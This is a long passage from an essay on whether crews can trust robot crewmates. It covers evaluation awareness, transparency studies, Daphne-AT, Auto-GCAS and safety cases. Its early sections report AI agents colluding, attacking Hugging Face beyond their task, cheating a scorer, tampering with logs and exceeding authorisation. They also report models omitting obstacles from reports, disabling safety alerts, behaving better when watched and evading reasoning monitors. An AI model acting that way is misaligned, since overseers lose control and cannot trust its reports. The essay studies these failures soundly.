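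Trusting a robot to carry a labelled bag along a clear corridor, like trusting an air pump, depends almost entirely on competence. Alignment matters more as the robot makes more decisions for itself, including what to report when it returns.

### What software agents did in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents that it meant to keep isolated from each other. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 agents had contacted one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although they recognised that this was outside their assigned task.

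METR concluded that the agents' main motive was apparently to find out how the automated scorer worked. Many of the agents had accidentally received impossible tasks, which they could pass only by cheating. Some also tampered with the records of their own actions. METR found small alterations in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

Some agents ran experiments that risked their own scores to get information for the others. A human who made such a sacrifice for a colleague would pass one of the "strain tests" that build trust in a team. But the agents' sacrifice served a group of machines in a project that their operators had not authorised. Cooperative behaviour is therefore weak evidence of benevolence unless one also knows whom it benefits.

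The incident doesn't show how common such conduct is. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and most took no part in the exchange. Their task was to break into software, so attacking a computer system was closer to what they were assigned than it would be for a robot sent to a locker. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and left much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full inquiry should also establish whether particular training runs reinforced the misconduct and whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances.

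Two months later, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model tended to go beyond what it was authorised to do without checking back, and sometimes described its actions inaccurately, though it was better than its predecessor at complex tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that it had become less prone to stopping before a job was finished. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to balance persistence with staying within scope.

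A robot's designers face the same trade-off. If the locker door sticks, a robot that gives up at once is useless, but one that forces the door may break something the crew needs. GPT-6.1 Astra is only one model, but it shows that a system can get better at finishing jobs while getting worse at respecting limits, so a crew can't assume that a more capable version will also be more obedient.

OpenAI's next release was only a partial improvement. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes the company's assessment that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. On a ship, a robot with this tendency might deliver the scanner without mentioning that it hit a wall on the way.

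How far these findings apply to a robot depends on its design. The part that interprets requests, plans the errand and reports back may well be a language model like those in software agents, and could behave as they do. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes another OpenAI case that would transfer easily to robots. A user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and the agent turned off safety alerts because it took them to be messages too. A robot told not to disturb a sleeping patient could similarly silence a monitor because it took the alarm to be a disturbance.

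The part that turns a plan into arm movements learns from demonstrations and simulated practice, so the coin experiment is probably a better guide to its faults. A robot also works slowly and where people can see it, and engineers can limit its force and its access to other computers. It may run a smaller model, which would be worse at elaborate scheming, though not necessarily more honest. But restoring a backup can't repair physical damage, such as a cracked scanner. These are inferences from the design, and only tests on the robot could confirm them.

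### Conduct under test

Tests of conduct lose some of their value if the system can tell it is being tested. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes how an AI model might exploit this by doing badly on purpose to hide an ability, or by seeming safer and more cooperative than it is.

The cost to the tester is easy to calculate. Suppose a robot would break a safety rule in a share *b* of real situations, but never does so when it recognises a test, and it recognises a share *r* of tests at random. Each test then catches it with probability *b*(1 − *r*), and by the formula for clean runs, the number of clean tests needed for 95% confidence that the robot isn't like this is about

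*n* ≈ 3 / [*b*(1 − *r*)]

With *b* at 20%, 14 clean tests are enough if the robot never recognises a test. The tester needs 149 if the robot recognises 90% of tests and 1,497 if it recognises 99%, but no number is enough if it recognises every test.

Real models don't fully fit this picture. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how well six OpenAI models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points according to Infobae. The models' reasoning described the situation as a test in 57% to 84% of test cases and 5% to 23% of real ones.

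The likely reason is that they guessed wrong about what the test was for. The model succeeded in 61% of test runs where it worked out that the point was to respect warnings, but in 23% of those where it thought the point was to resist planted malicious instructions, perhaps because it mistook the genuine warning for a trick. Hsu and Arnesen checked this by telling models that they were being tested, which made no significant difference, and by telling them the right or wrong purpose, which moved the results substantially in opposite directions. The test cases only approximately matched real ones, but models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use, according to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, so the test was still useful for comparing them.

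Other evidence suggests that, as people usually fear, an agent may behave better when told it is being measured. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting forbidden shortcut. It took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the environment measured agents' behaviour. The line barely affected the previous version, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. But someone who tested the new version only with that line would have concluded that it took the shortcut about a fifth as often as it did without the line.

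Small models can also behave differently when they might be watched. Fadelli, in *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*, describes an experiment by Ray, Srivastava and colleagues on ten models, some small enough to run on modest computers. Their rate of following a rule differed by about 5 to 50 percentage points depending on whether a cue suggested that anyone might monitor their answers.

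Test environments may also need to become more realistic over time, because newer models may recognise as artificial an environment that earlier models did not. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from showing almost no sign of recognising tests to nearly the American level within months.

A robot's motion sensors can distinguish a rehearsal on Earth from a flight to Mars, however realistic the mock-up cabin looks, because the robot is weightless only during the flight. Whether its software would use this difference is unknown, but engineers can't remove it. Unannounced drills during the flight would avoid the problem, because the robot would be weightless in both the drills and the real tasks.

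### Reasoning, internals and varied tests

If a system's behavior in tests can mislead, engineers can examine how it arrived at that behavior. Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and a person or a second program can read it. METR relied on such reasoning to work out why the agents attacked Hugging Face. Unlike a record of actions, written reasoning can reveal an intention before any harm is done.

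But a model's stated reasons may not be the ones that produced its action. In 2025, OpenAI trained two models to consider a written rule against covert action before acting. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% of test cases in one model and from 8.7% to 0.3% in the other. OpenAI warned that better recognition of tests might explain part of the fall, and that the result depended on being able to trust the models' written reasoning. Written reasoning may also be becoming weaker evidence. According to the OpenAI assessment that thezvi quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

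Lumbroso proposes that an agent should state, for each important choice, the condition under which it would have chosen differently, so that someone else can test its reasons without assuming they are sincere. If the robot says it took the long way round because a cargo bag blocked the corridor, the engineer can move the bag and see whether the robot takes the short way. A false reason can fail this check, but the engineer has no way to test a reason like "I chose the best route". Lumbroso also mentions a convention that every report of finished work must name what the agent did not verify, which would suit a robot that can't tell whether a scanner still works after a knock.

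A more direct approach is to look inside the network. Researchers try to find patterns of internal activity that correspond to particular ideas, including the idea that the current situation is a test. They can then detect the idea even when the model's output doesn't mention it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic did this for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from its behavioural audit, internal readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model, compared with 32% for an earlier model, Opus 5.

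Cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's conduct. A crew would need that estimate more than the 43% figure. A robot that knows it is in a drill is fine if it behaves the same anyway, which Cheema calls evaluation invariance. The readings also depend on a second AI model's scoring, so they are an interpretation of the network rather than a direct measurement of its aims.

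Testers can also change the situation so that different aims would lead to different behavior, as when the coin was moved. OpenAI now gives AI agents large amounts of computing power to search for circumstances in which a model misbehaves. Infobae reports that these searches have found models using other people's credentials and making up records. Such a search is better than a fixed test at finding faults nobody thought of, but if it finds none, there may still be faults in circumstances it didn't cover.

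None of these methods is strong enough alone, so outside assessors have begun to combine them. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, describes a November 2026 agreement under which Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, whether hard tests bring out such behaviour, whether it has occurred in internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. A crew could never gather evidence on the first question itself, because that evidence is in the developer's training records.

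### Inferring motives from conduct

The medical officer can't observe the flight engineer's motives directly either. She infers them from what he does, and he knows when an examiner is watching. People have also hidden bad intentions from close colleagues for years. One could argue that the robot is in the same position and deserves the same benefit of the doubt.

By Bayes' rule, when conduct fits several aims equally well, their relative probabilities depend only on how likely each aim was beforehand. The medical officer can judge this better for a human engineer than for a robot because she knows a great deal about what people want, partly from being a person herself. An engineer who fetches scanners reliably for two years could in theory care only about walking to lockers, but no one has ever met such a person. A trained network can actually have an aim that odd, as the coin example showed.

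Langosco and colleagues point out that people, too, pursue substitutes for the goal that shaped them. Evolution selected for having descendants, and people care about food and love instead. But people have had thousands of years to learn what these substitutes are, and they share most of them. The engineer's wish to be liked and his fear of suffocating are both useful to the crew. Nobody knows a new robot's substitutes as well, and the next update may change them.

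Pretence is also harder for people than for robots. A candidate who only pretends to be considerate has to keep it up throughout training, in front of people who are good at reading faces. A robot can behave consistently without tiring, and its makers chose its pleasant manner. If one human has bad motives, the rest of the crew probably doesn't share them, whereas two robots with the same software may have the same wrong aim and fail together.

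Engineers can study the robot in ways they could not study the flight engineer. They can copy it, erase the copy's memory of earlier trials, and put it in a smoke-filled corridor a thousand times with small changes while reading its internal activity. At present a crew has worse grounds for judging the robot's aims than the flight engineer's, but it might eventually have better ones if the tests became realistic enough and the readings reliable enough.

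## Sharing information and authority in a crew

Engineers on the ground can test a thousand copies of the robot in a smoky corridor, but the medical officer has to judge a single robot during an errand, and she depends largely on what it reports as it works. The crew also has to decide what the robot may do without asking, since a robot that explains its actions well can still act when it should have waited.

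### Three levels of transparency

Transparency is a machine's communication of what it is doing, why, what it expects next and how sure it is. Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed an influential model of it in 2014, with three levels. They built on Mica Endsley's account of how people keep track of a changing situation, which is by noticing what is there, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen. On its way to fetch the scanner, the robot could send one message at each level:

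- **Level 1, current action and goal:** "I am going to the aft locker to fetch the ultrasound scanner."
- **Level 2, reasons:** "I am taking the long way round because a cargo bag is blocking the corridor."
- **Level 3, projected outcome and uncertainty:** "I expect to be back in six minutes. There is a one in five chance that the scanner is not in this locker."

The medical officer learns from the first message where to look if the robot doesn't come back. The second lets her correct the robot if she knows the engineer moved the bag ten minutes ago. The third probably helps her most in deciding how far to rely on the robot, because it shows how this errand differs from the average one.

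Suppose three-quarters of the robot's errands are easy, and it succeeds on 95% of those but only 55% of the hard ones, or 85% overall. As in the earlier example, an uncaught error wastes 20 minutes, and a check takes three minutes and catches nine errors in ten. If the medical officer can't tell an easy errand from a hard one, she still loses the least time by leaving the robot unwatched, an average of 3 minutes per errand. If the robot tells her which kind it is, she can check only the hard ones, and the average loss falls to about 1.7 minutes even though the robot's success rate hasn't changed.

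This works only if the robot's estimates are accurate. If it gives errands a 55% chance of success, about 55% of them should succeed, and the crew can check that in the log. A learning robot might get worse at handling loose probes but keep giving its old estimate. A robot can also leave things out of its reports, as OpenAI found when its GPT-6.2 models failed to mention obstacles.

### Better judgement or just more trust

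More information could make people trust a machine more, whether or not it deserves that trust. To test this, researchers need a machine that is sometimes wrong, so they can see whether people accept its good advice and reject its bad advice.

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in which thirty people directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles with help from a software agent. The agent recommended a first-choice and a second-choice plan for each mission. When it also gave its reasons and its uncertainty, people were better at accepting its first choice when it was right and rejecting it when it was wrong. Their trust also rose, without an increase in workload. This is good evidence that transparency can help people calibrate their trust.

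Julia Wright, Jessie Chen and Shan Lakhmani got a less encouraging result in *Agent Transparency and Reliability in Human–Robot Interaction*, a US Army study from 2020. Participants watched a simulated robot travel with a squad of soldiers and judged how reliable it was. The robot's reliability affected their judgements much more than its explanations did. People who saw it make a mistake kept rating it lower even when it made no more, however fully it explained itself. Their ratings slowly recovered, but they remained less confident in them than people who had never seen an error.

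That is partly reassuring, because a robot that works badly shouldn't be able to gain a crew's trust by explaining itself well. But the participants were only rating the robot and had no decision to make using its reasons, whereas Mercado's participants had to choose between plans, and the agent's reasons were relevant to that choice.

A newer Army experiment found that transparency can do harm. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026) had 24 Army aviators manage several tasks at once on a simulator, as in the earlier Army study of 17 aviators. Software estimated each pilot's workload and either offered to take over a task or took it over without asking. The display showed what the automation was doing and why in only half the sessions.

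The transparent display increased the pilots' workload and made them worse at handling several tasks at once and monitoring systems. They also understood the situation less well and were worse at predicting what would happen next. Transparency alone didn't significantly increase their trust, although an experiment with 24 pilots could have missed a modest effect.

These results seem to conflict, but the aviators had little use for the reasons because they already had several tasks and the explanation was one more thing to read. Vogl and colleagues recommend a plain display by default, with explanations on demand or in particular phases of flight. The medical officer would probably want something similar. While she is treating a patient, the robot should interrupt her about its uncertainty only if that might change what she does, and give its reasons only when she asks.

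### Daphne-AT with students and with trained crews

Daphne-AT is a software assistant that helps people detect, diagnose and repair faults in life support. Researchers at Texas A&M University have tested it with crews who lived in a mock spacecraft habitat for weeks, whereas pilots on a simulator work for only an hour or so at a time.

Daphne-AT monitors readings such as oxygen and carbon dioxide levels and alerts the crew when one leaves its normal range. It then draws on a knowledge graph, a network of several hundred linked facts about components, their faults and the procedures for fixing them (Selva, Josan and colleagues, 2022, *Virtual Assistant for Anomaly Resolution in Long Duration Exploration Missions*). It is an assistant rather than a crewmate because it suggests a cause and a procedure, and people make the repair.

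*Results from First Laboratory Testing of Virtual Assistant Daphne-AT*, by Josan, Dutta and colleagues, reports the laboratory study. Twelve people with a background in science or engineering, averaging about 25 years old, worked in a virtual model of the habitat. Each tackled five faults with Daphne-AT and five without it.

| Measure | Without Daphne-AT | With Daphne-AT |
|---|---|---|
| Faults correctly identified, diagnosed and resolved, out of five | 2.7 | 4.1 |
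| Mental workload score | 66.0 | 45.5 |
| Situational awareness score | 4.41 | 5.19 |

The first two differences were statistically significant, and the third fell just short. More than 70% of the participants considered the assistant reliable and trustworthy. Each person worked under both conditions, so differences in skill between people can't explain the gain. But the researchers designed the faults around the habitat's systems, and the knowledge graph came largely from the procedures for those systems. So the study doesn't show how well Daphne-AT would work on a fault missing from its graph, which is the kind a Mars crew would most need help with.

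The habitat is the Human Exploration Research Analog (HERA) at NASA's Johnson Space Center, where crews of four live for 45 days. Each crew member first worked alone on six faults, three with Daphne-AT and three without. The crew then worked together on six harder faults, split the same way. After the first mission, which ended in December 2021, Selva and colleagues wrote that all results so far showed significant improvements.

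The final results were less favourable. Daphne-AT made no significant difference to how long the HERA crews took to resolve faults, according to Texas A&M Engineering, the university's news service. The crews included NASA engineers and pilots, while the laboratory participants were graduate students. Daniel Selva, who leads the project, attributes part of the difference in results to training and experience. The HERA crews also had more time with the assistant and more practice at resolving faults.

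The laboratory scores suggest why experience matters so much. Students resolved 54% of the faults without help and 82% with it. A crew that already resolved 95% on its own could gain at most five percentage points, and an experiment of this size would be unlikely to detect that. The two results also measure different things, since an assistant could help people find the right repair without helping them turn a valve faster.

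The assistant also had practical faults. Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2022) report in *Virtual Assistants for Anomaly Treatment* that its speech recognition was much worse inside HERA than in the laboratory, probably because of echo, and confused words such as "two" and "too". This drop in performance is a small case of distribution shift. Crew members needed to talk to the assistant while their hands were busy with equipment, but the researchers abandoned the speech interface for the campaign.

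This first version also couldn't use anything the crew told it. An engineer might see that a filter was clean, but Daphne-AT would still consider a clogged filter possible because the sensor readings were consistent with one. This would probably hinder experienced people more than students, because experienced people have more observations worth adding. Show notes for an interview with Selva on the podcast network TWiT (2025) list experience, trust and task complexity as influences on how much the assistant helped. They also mention a comparison with emergency charts, which a trained crew can already read quickly.

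Trust didn't clearly rise or fall with expertise. Josan (2024), in *Effects of Using a Virtual Assistant on Human Trust in Automation*, gives average scores on the Jian questionnaire:

| Setting | Participants | Average trust score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, working alone | 12 | 30.67 | 2.83 |
| HERA, working alone | 16 | 25.95 | 3.03 |
| HERA, working as a crew | 16 | 30.60 | 3.14 |

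The gap of 4.7 points between students and HERA participants working alone looks interesting, but its 95% interval runs from about 3 points in the opposite direction to 13 points in this one. Chance could easily have produced it. Josan gives no range for the scores, so they also can't show whether trust was high or low in absolute terms. (There is some doubt about numbers as well. Josan counts 16 people on four missions, while Texas A&M Engineering mentions eight crews of four.)

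A space agency that tested an assistant only on students could therefore expect a benefit that its astronauts wouldn't get. The solution may be to divide the work better between the assistant and the crew, rather than to improve the assistant's diagnoses. Dutta and colleagues were developing a version that asks for help when two causes fit the same readings. If the cause could be either a clogged filter or a faulty sensor, the assistant would ask someone to look at the filter and then revise its diagnosis. Such a request shows a busy crew that the assistant is uncertain and what they can check.

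### Who acts when nobody answers

Daphne-AT gives advice and leaves decisions to people, but a robot crewmate has to act. The crew can give it authority in three ways, which differ mainly in what happens if no human responds. Planning should focus on that case, because people are most likely not to respond when they are overloaded, asleep or unconscious.

| Arrangement | If nobody responds | A task it might suit |
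|---|---|---|
| Consent: the robot proposes an action and waits | Nothing happens | Taking a drug out of the medical store |
| Veto: the robot announces an action and carries it out after a delay | The robot acts | Clearing cargo from a corridor |
| Takeover: the robot acts at once, and a human can override it | The robot is already acting | Closing a valve on a leaking line |

A veto is of little use unless the robot waits long enough for someone to hear its announcement, understand it and answer. On the way to Mars, a controller on Earth could veto only actions that can wait 44 minutes, so someone on board must hold almost every veto that matters. A robot that needs consent may instead act too late. For example, the cabin could lose its air while the robot waits for permission to close a valve.

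Any crew member, whatever their rank, should probably be able to stop the robot, for the same reason that a junior officer should be able to challenge a captain. But stopping can hurt someone if the robot freezes while holding a hatch open or lets go of a heavy case that is still moving. Designers therefore have to work out a safe way to stop for each task, and the crew has to practise it.

For routine work, some evidence favours consent. In the experiment by Vogl and colleagues, how the automation took over a task affected trust more than the display did. When pilots chose to hand over a task, they understood the situation better through the handover, their reliance matched the automation more closely, and they spent less time watching tasks they had already handed over. The worst combination was a forced handover with a transparent display, so explaining a decision does not seem to make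 up for denying someone the choice.

### Auto-GCAS

Fighter pilots nevertheless accept a system that takes control without their approval. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) flies an aircraft away from the ground when the pilot is about to hit it. The Air Force Research Laboratory, Lockheed Martin and NASA developed it to prevent accidents in which a working aircraft flies into terrain because the pilot is distracted, disoriented or unconscious. Air Force News Agency's *Partnership refines, integrates life-saving auto collision avoidance technology* (2012) counts 34 such F-16 accidents in the US Air Force between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths. They account for 75% of all F-16 pilot fatalities, according to Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024).

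Auto GCAS compares the aircraft's position and path with a stored map of the terrain. If a collision is imminent, it prompts the pilot to act, as Host explains in *Lockheed Martin begins integration of Auto GCAS into F-35As*. If the pilot doesn't respond, it takes control, steers clear of the ground and then returns control to the pilot. According to Defence Blog, it runs in the background without pilot input, and the pilot can override it.

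Pilots were at first unwilling to give up control to the system and feared nuisance alerts, according to Service to America Medals, an awards programme for US government employees. The fear was reasonable, because fighters often fly low on purpose. Suppose one low manoeuvre in 100,000 would end in a crash, and the system wrongly took over in one safe manoeuvre in 1,000. It would then take over needlessly about 100 times for every pilot it saved. Pilots would probably switch it off, and some of the needless takeovers could be dangerous.

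The designers dealt with this by making the system wait. It continually calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up hard now, and acts only when that path would barely clear the terrain. By then, an alert pilot would nearly always have pulled up already. The designers also ranked their aims, putting doing no harm first, not impeding the pilot second, and preventing collisions third. They accepted that the system might fail to prevent some crashes so that it would rarely interfere.

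Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that a pilot from an allied air force lost consciousness during a training manoeuvre, and the system saved him by rolling his F-16 upright. By July 2026 it had saved 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, Lockheed Martin told The Aviationist in *Lockheed Martin’s Ethos for Seamless, Cross-Platform Autonomy in Future Battlespaces* (2026). Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® AI and Autonomy* gives the same numbers for F-16s since late 2014, from 12 separate saves, or roughly one pilot a year.

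These figures come from the maker and include only successes. A full track record would also include crashes the system failed to prevent and unnecessary takeovers. Still, the survival of a pilot who was unconscious is strong evidence that the system can save lives, and the first save, within weeks of installation, changed many pilots' minds.

Nhut Ho and colleagues interviewed US Air Force F-16 pilots during Auto-GCAS's early service for *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (2017). The pilots generally accepted and trusted the system. Their trust grew as it performed reliably and saved lives, but they kept a healthy scepticism. When something went wrong, they tended to blame the hardware rather than the system's basic design. They said an activation didn't damage a pilot's reputation, which matters because people may switch off a protective system that embarrasses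 them.

Ho and colleagues found that a display cue that warns pilots when the safety system is about to activate could also change how they flew. A pilot who descends until the cue appears is using the system to judge how low to fly, and has given up some of the margin it was meant to add.

### Which lessons survive when the system learns

Auto-GCAS doesn't learn. It follows fixed rules that engineers wrote and can inspect, and it has one job with a clear measure of success. The limits on its authority are the easiest part to copy for a robot crewmate. Engineers can restrict a learned system to a single kind of emergency, let it act only when a human no longer has time, give people an override, and make it return control afterwards. They can put these limits in a fixed program around the learned part, as they did with the planner on Astrobee.

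Waiting until the last moment, as Auto-GCAS does, is harder to copy. It works because engineers can calculate an aircraft's recovery path well, but no comparable calculation shows how long treatment for an internal bleed can wait. Taking over is also easy to justify when the aircraft would otherwise hit a mountain, whereas a robot that shuts a hatch to contain smoke could trap someone on the wrong side.

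A good service record is a weaker basis for trusting robots that keep learning than for trusting Auto-GCAS. Every F-16 with the same software gives some evidence about the others, so a pilot can reasonably trust the system because it saved someone he has never met. One robot's record is weaker evidence about another if each learns separately. A pilot can also learn roughly when Auto-GCAS will act, and that knowledge can stay accurate for years. If a robot revised its own threshold for taking over, what its crewmates had learned about when it would act could become out of date, perhaps without anyone noticing.

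The pilots' habit of blaming hardware would be riskier with a learned system. When a system follows fixed rules that engineers can inspect, they can find out whether a bad sensor reading or a bad rule caused a failure. In a neural network that turns camera images into movements, sensor errors and learned errors are hard to separate, so a crew that always blamed the camera might miss a fault in what the robot had learned.

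A test squadron tests the fixes engineers make to Auto-GCAS when problems turn up in the field, but no squadron tests the changes a robot makes to itself in flight. The Air Force is already trying learned software in a similar protective role. Defense Daily's *USAF Test Pilot School And Lockheed Martin Collaborate On Automatic SAM Avoidance* describes Have Remy, a project that uses AI to help fighters avoid surface-to-air missiles. According to The Aviationist, the project has so far worked with "clean" data and will use realistic, unfiltered data next. The project therefore can't yet show whether pilots would trust a learned system as they trust Auto-GCAS.

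### Why people make poor backups

Auto-GCAS is a backup for a human, and its monitoring doesn't lapse from boredom. Most plans for robots reverse the roles and rely on a person to watch the machine and step in when it fails. People are bad at this, especially when the machine is reliable.

One reason is that someone watching a reliable robot rarely sees it fail. At five errands a day, a robot that fails 15% of the time fails about three times every four days, which keeps the medical officer alert, but one that fails once in 1,000 errands fails about once in 200 days. For months, each check would take a little of her time and find nothing wrong. It makes sense for her to check less often, but she gets no warning when she is checking too rarely. Attention also fades even when people are trying to keep watch. In laboratory tasks that require people to spot rare signals, they commonly start to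 miss more of them within half an hour.

Vogl and colleagues cite research dating back to 1980 that found operators with too little to do become bored and less vigilant. Pilots may also lose skills they no longer practise. Lisanne Bainbridge described in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) how automation handles the ordinary cases and leaves people with the unusual ones, which require the most skill, when they are least practised.

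In an invented example, a robot makes an error on 10% of errands and a watchful crew member catches 80% of the errors, so 2% of errands go wrong unnoticed. An update cuts the robot's error rate to 3%, but the crew member relaxes and catches only 30% of errors. Now 2.1% of errands go wrong unnoticed, so the team is slightly less safe even though the robot makes fewer than a third as many errors.

Safety calculations often multiply the chance that the machine fails by the chance that its human backup fails. This is valid only if the two failures are independent, and here they aren't, because the machine's success causes the human to lapse. Using the old 80% after the update would give an estimate that 0.6% of errands go wrong unnoticed, less than a third of the true figure.

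After noticing a failure, the medical officer still has to find out where the robot is, what it has already done and what state it has left things in, while her patient waits. If the robot has been managing a drug infusion for six hours, she may need several minutes before she can safely take over. A crew shouldn't count on a human backup for failures that cause harm before a person can take over.

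Vogl and colleagues recall that Neil Armstrong took over from Apollo 11's automated descent system in 1969 and avoided what could have been a disastrous landing. He had trained intensively for that landing and had nothing else to attend to, so his success doesn't show that a bored supervisor could do the same. A crew can keep human backups useful by having people do some of the robot's errands themselves and by planting occasional errors for them to find. Planted errors do no harm, and they help the crew estimate how many real ones they are likely to miss.

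### Adjusting autonomy during the mission

If people can't watch a robot all the time, the crew might give it more freedom in some situations and less in others, which engineers call variable autonomy. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *ISS robot teaming 'Surface Avatar' test successfully concludes* (2025) reports that NASA astronaut Jonny Kim, aboard the International Space Station, directed four robots at a simulated Martian site in Germany. He could run them semi-autonomously or fully autonomously as the work required. Directing the robots was his job at the time, so he had attention to spare for choosing the level himself.

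Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, propose that robots should help decide how authority is shared. They aim to keep trust high enough for the task, which they call "satisficing" trust. Mapping an empty building with a rover requires little trust from the team, but flying an unreliable drone near civilians requires more than the team is likely to have. If trust is too low for the task, the robot can try to raise it, or a human can take more control so that the task requires less trust.

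Before the mission, the team would fill in a trust questionnaire and learn how the robot makes decisions and where it is likely to fail. They would also write down who makes which decisions and what triggers a change in autonomy. During the mission, the robot would estimate trust from signs such as how often people delegate to it, override it or keep their distance, and perhaps from heart rate or gaze. A Bayesian network would combine these signs into a probability that each teammate trusts the robot enough. If that probability fell too low, the robot might explain itself or hand over control. If people seemed to trust it more than its abilities justified, it would warn them of its limits. Afterwards, the team would review the logs to judge whether another response would have been better.

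The evidence for measuring trust from movement is thin. In an experiment with 22 participants, Webb and colleagues tracked each participant and two robots as they searched a space of about 200 square metres. Changes in a participant's reported trust correlated with how closely they moved in step with the robot they used most. In one condition, the researchers cut communication with the robots, and a participant complained, "If that was a real gas leak, I'd be dead." Webb and Hunt suggest that the loss of trust then disrupted coordination. But the correlation doesn't show which caused the other, and a person may also fall out of step with a robot because the room is crowded. In a spacecraft cabin, where everyone floats and nobody can keep much distance, movement might reflect trust quite differently.

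Delegation is also an ambiguous sign of trust. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the medical officer has lost trust in the robot. If she has, there is an 80% chance that she gives it fewer errands this week. If she hasn't, there is still a 40% chance that she does so, perhaps because her patient has recovered. When she gives it fewer errands, the probability that she has lost trust is therefore only one in three. A robot that responded with apologies and explanations would waste her time in the other two cases out of three. The Army study of 17 aviators found no link between their trust scores and their use of automation, so delegation could be an even weaker sign of trust in a real crew.

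"Sufficient" trust also needs an upper limit, to guard against overtrust. The proposal includes ways to reduce excessive trust, but to know when to use them, the robot would need a sound estimate of its own ability. If the robot learned from training that rewarded high trust readings, it might learn to reassure the crew. It would be safer to let its trust estimates trigger only warnings and reductions in its own authority, and to leave any increase in authority to the crew.

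Webb and Hunt want humans to keep the decisions that involve values, such as whether to abandon a search to help a civilian. The robot must then be able to recognise such a decision, and a human must be ready to make it. Their framework is an outline, and the handover is one of the parts that most needs testing, because the robot would give up control when a person who hasn't been watching has the least time to catch up. HERA would be a suitable place to test it. Half the crews could set their robot's autonomy by hand while the other half let the robot adjust its own, and the researchers could time how long people took to regain control after each handover.

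## Who vouches for the robot and who answers for it

Few of the people who fly with a robot will have seen the tests that justify its authority. They have to take someone's word that it is fit for the job, as a first officer does with a captain she has just met. She can rely on the captain's examinations and licence, and a robot's makers can offer a safety case instead. It is less clear who would answer for the robot's failures.

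### A safety case for handing over tools

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Safety-critical industries used safety cases long before anyone proposed them for advanced AI.

It starts with a claim that names the system, the job and the setting. For example, the claim might be that a robot can pass hand tools to one astronaut in the cabin, with nobody else watching, without injuring her or setting a tool adrift. The claim "the robot is safe" would be useless because no test could support it.

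The argument breaks the claim into smaller ones that people can test. Suppose the engineers have found four ways a handover could go wrong, and argue that it is safe enough if the robot avoids all four. (The argument fails if there is a fifth that they missed.) Evidence, such as test results, supports each smaller claim. Assumptions are conditions that must hold for the evidence to count. The case might look like this:

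| Claim | Evidence | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| The arm can't hit or squeeze her hard enough to injure her | Tests of a fixed program that limits force and speed, whatever the learned software proposes | Blades and points are covered |
| The robot brings the tool she asked for | Tests of a fixed program that compares the tool's barcode with her request | Every tool has the right label |
| The robot lets go only when she has a firm hold. **Learning in service would undermine this claim.** | 2,995 test handovers in a row without an early release | She wears the same gloves as in the tests, and the robot's release rule hasn't changed since |
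| She can stop the robot at any point without it dropping anything | Drills in which astronauts stop it at each stage of a handover | It can hear her over the pump |

The last part is monitoring in use, which shows people when a claim or an assumption is no longer true. A camera could record every early release, and the crew could stop using the robot for handovers if it released early twice in any block of 500. The 2,995 clean handovers support an upper bound of 1 early release in 1,000. If that were still the true rate, this rule would cause a false alarm in about 9% of blocks. If the rate had risen to 1 in 100, the crew would detect the change in about 96% of blocks. But at five handovers a day, a block takes 100 days, so monitoring can't be the only protection.

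Suppose the robot keeps learning, and its training rewards quick handovers. The flight engineer tends to snatch tools, so the robot learns to let go sooner. The medical officer takes hold more slowly, and one day a wrench floats out of her reach and hits a valve. The 2,995 recorded handovers are evidence about a release rule that the robot no longer uses. The claims about force and barcodes still hold because they depend on fixed programs. Engineers could add a fixed program for the grip too, one that forbids release until someone has pulled on the tool with a set force for a fifth of a second. The robot could then keep adjusting its timing within that limit.

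### Assuring the part that learned

The University of York has a method for making this kind of argument about a machine-learned part, called Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, or AMLAS. Richard Hawkins and colleagues, including Ibrahim Habli, published it in 2021. It has six stages, and each one produces evidence and an argument that the evidence is good enough. For the robot's release rule, they might go as follows:

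1. **Scope.** The engineers state what the learned part does and which hazard it has to control, in this case a tool coming loose.
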